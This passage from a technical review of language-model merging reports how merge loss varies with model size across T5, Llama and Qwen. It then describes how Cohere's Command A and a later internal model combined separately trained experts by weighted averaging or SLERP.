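Larger models do not reliably merge better. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the mean loss from uniform averaging fell from 29% to 20% as T5 grew from 0.2 to 3 billion parameters. But it rose from 17% to 22% between Llama models of 3 and 8 billion, and from 14% to 19% as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 14 billion. WNLI, the pronoun task with far-below-chance scores, caused most of the rise for Qwen. Without it, the mean loss was almost flat, at 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6% for the three Qwen sizes.

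Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The default merge of mathematics and code experts scored 19.2 points below the base model at 1.5 billion parameters and 18.5 points below it at 7 billion. With T5, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* found the same effect of overtraining at all three model sizes it tested. Task arithmetic performed best at an intermediate training length and worse after longer training.

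### Merging in production

*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere used merging to build a model with 111 billion parameters. Separate teams trained experts for skills such as code, safety and reasoning, and the company combined them by weighted averaging, once after supervised training and again after training on people's preferences between answers. Staff searched for the proportions by hand. They also tried SLERP and task vectors but found no significant improvement.

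Cohere started every expert it planned to merge from the same model, which already followed general instructions, and included a small amount of data from the other domains in each expert's training. It also made merges that left out one expert at a time, to find any expert that was harming the others. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data could do this. The strongest reasoning experts sometimes produced worse merges, and Cohere concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than each expert's own performance.

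Cohere trained the merged model further to repair any damage and to match people's preferences, so the final scores do not isolate the effect of averaging. The final model scored lower than the code expert at translating COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python (55.7% against 64.6%), and higher at fixing real software problems (26.8% against 23.4%).

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar approach for a company's internal language model. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train three experts from one fine-tuned model, because long training in a single domain had damaged general performance. They merged the experts with SLERP and chose the proportions by testing many combinations. Unlike Cohere, they dropped post-merge training because it brought no overall improvement.

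Cohere could produce a new merge quickly, but running the 500 separate measures it used to guide the final model took far more computation than the averaging. Lee and colleagues' score, which uses only the weights, could rule out some bad merges before testing. It could not choose among the good ones, because it estimates the risk of collapse and not how much skill the merged model keeps.
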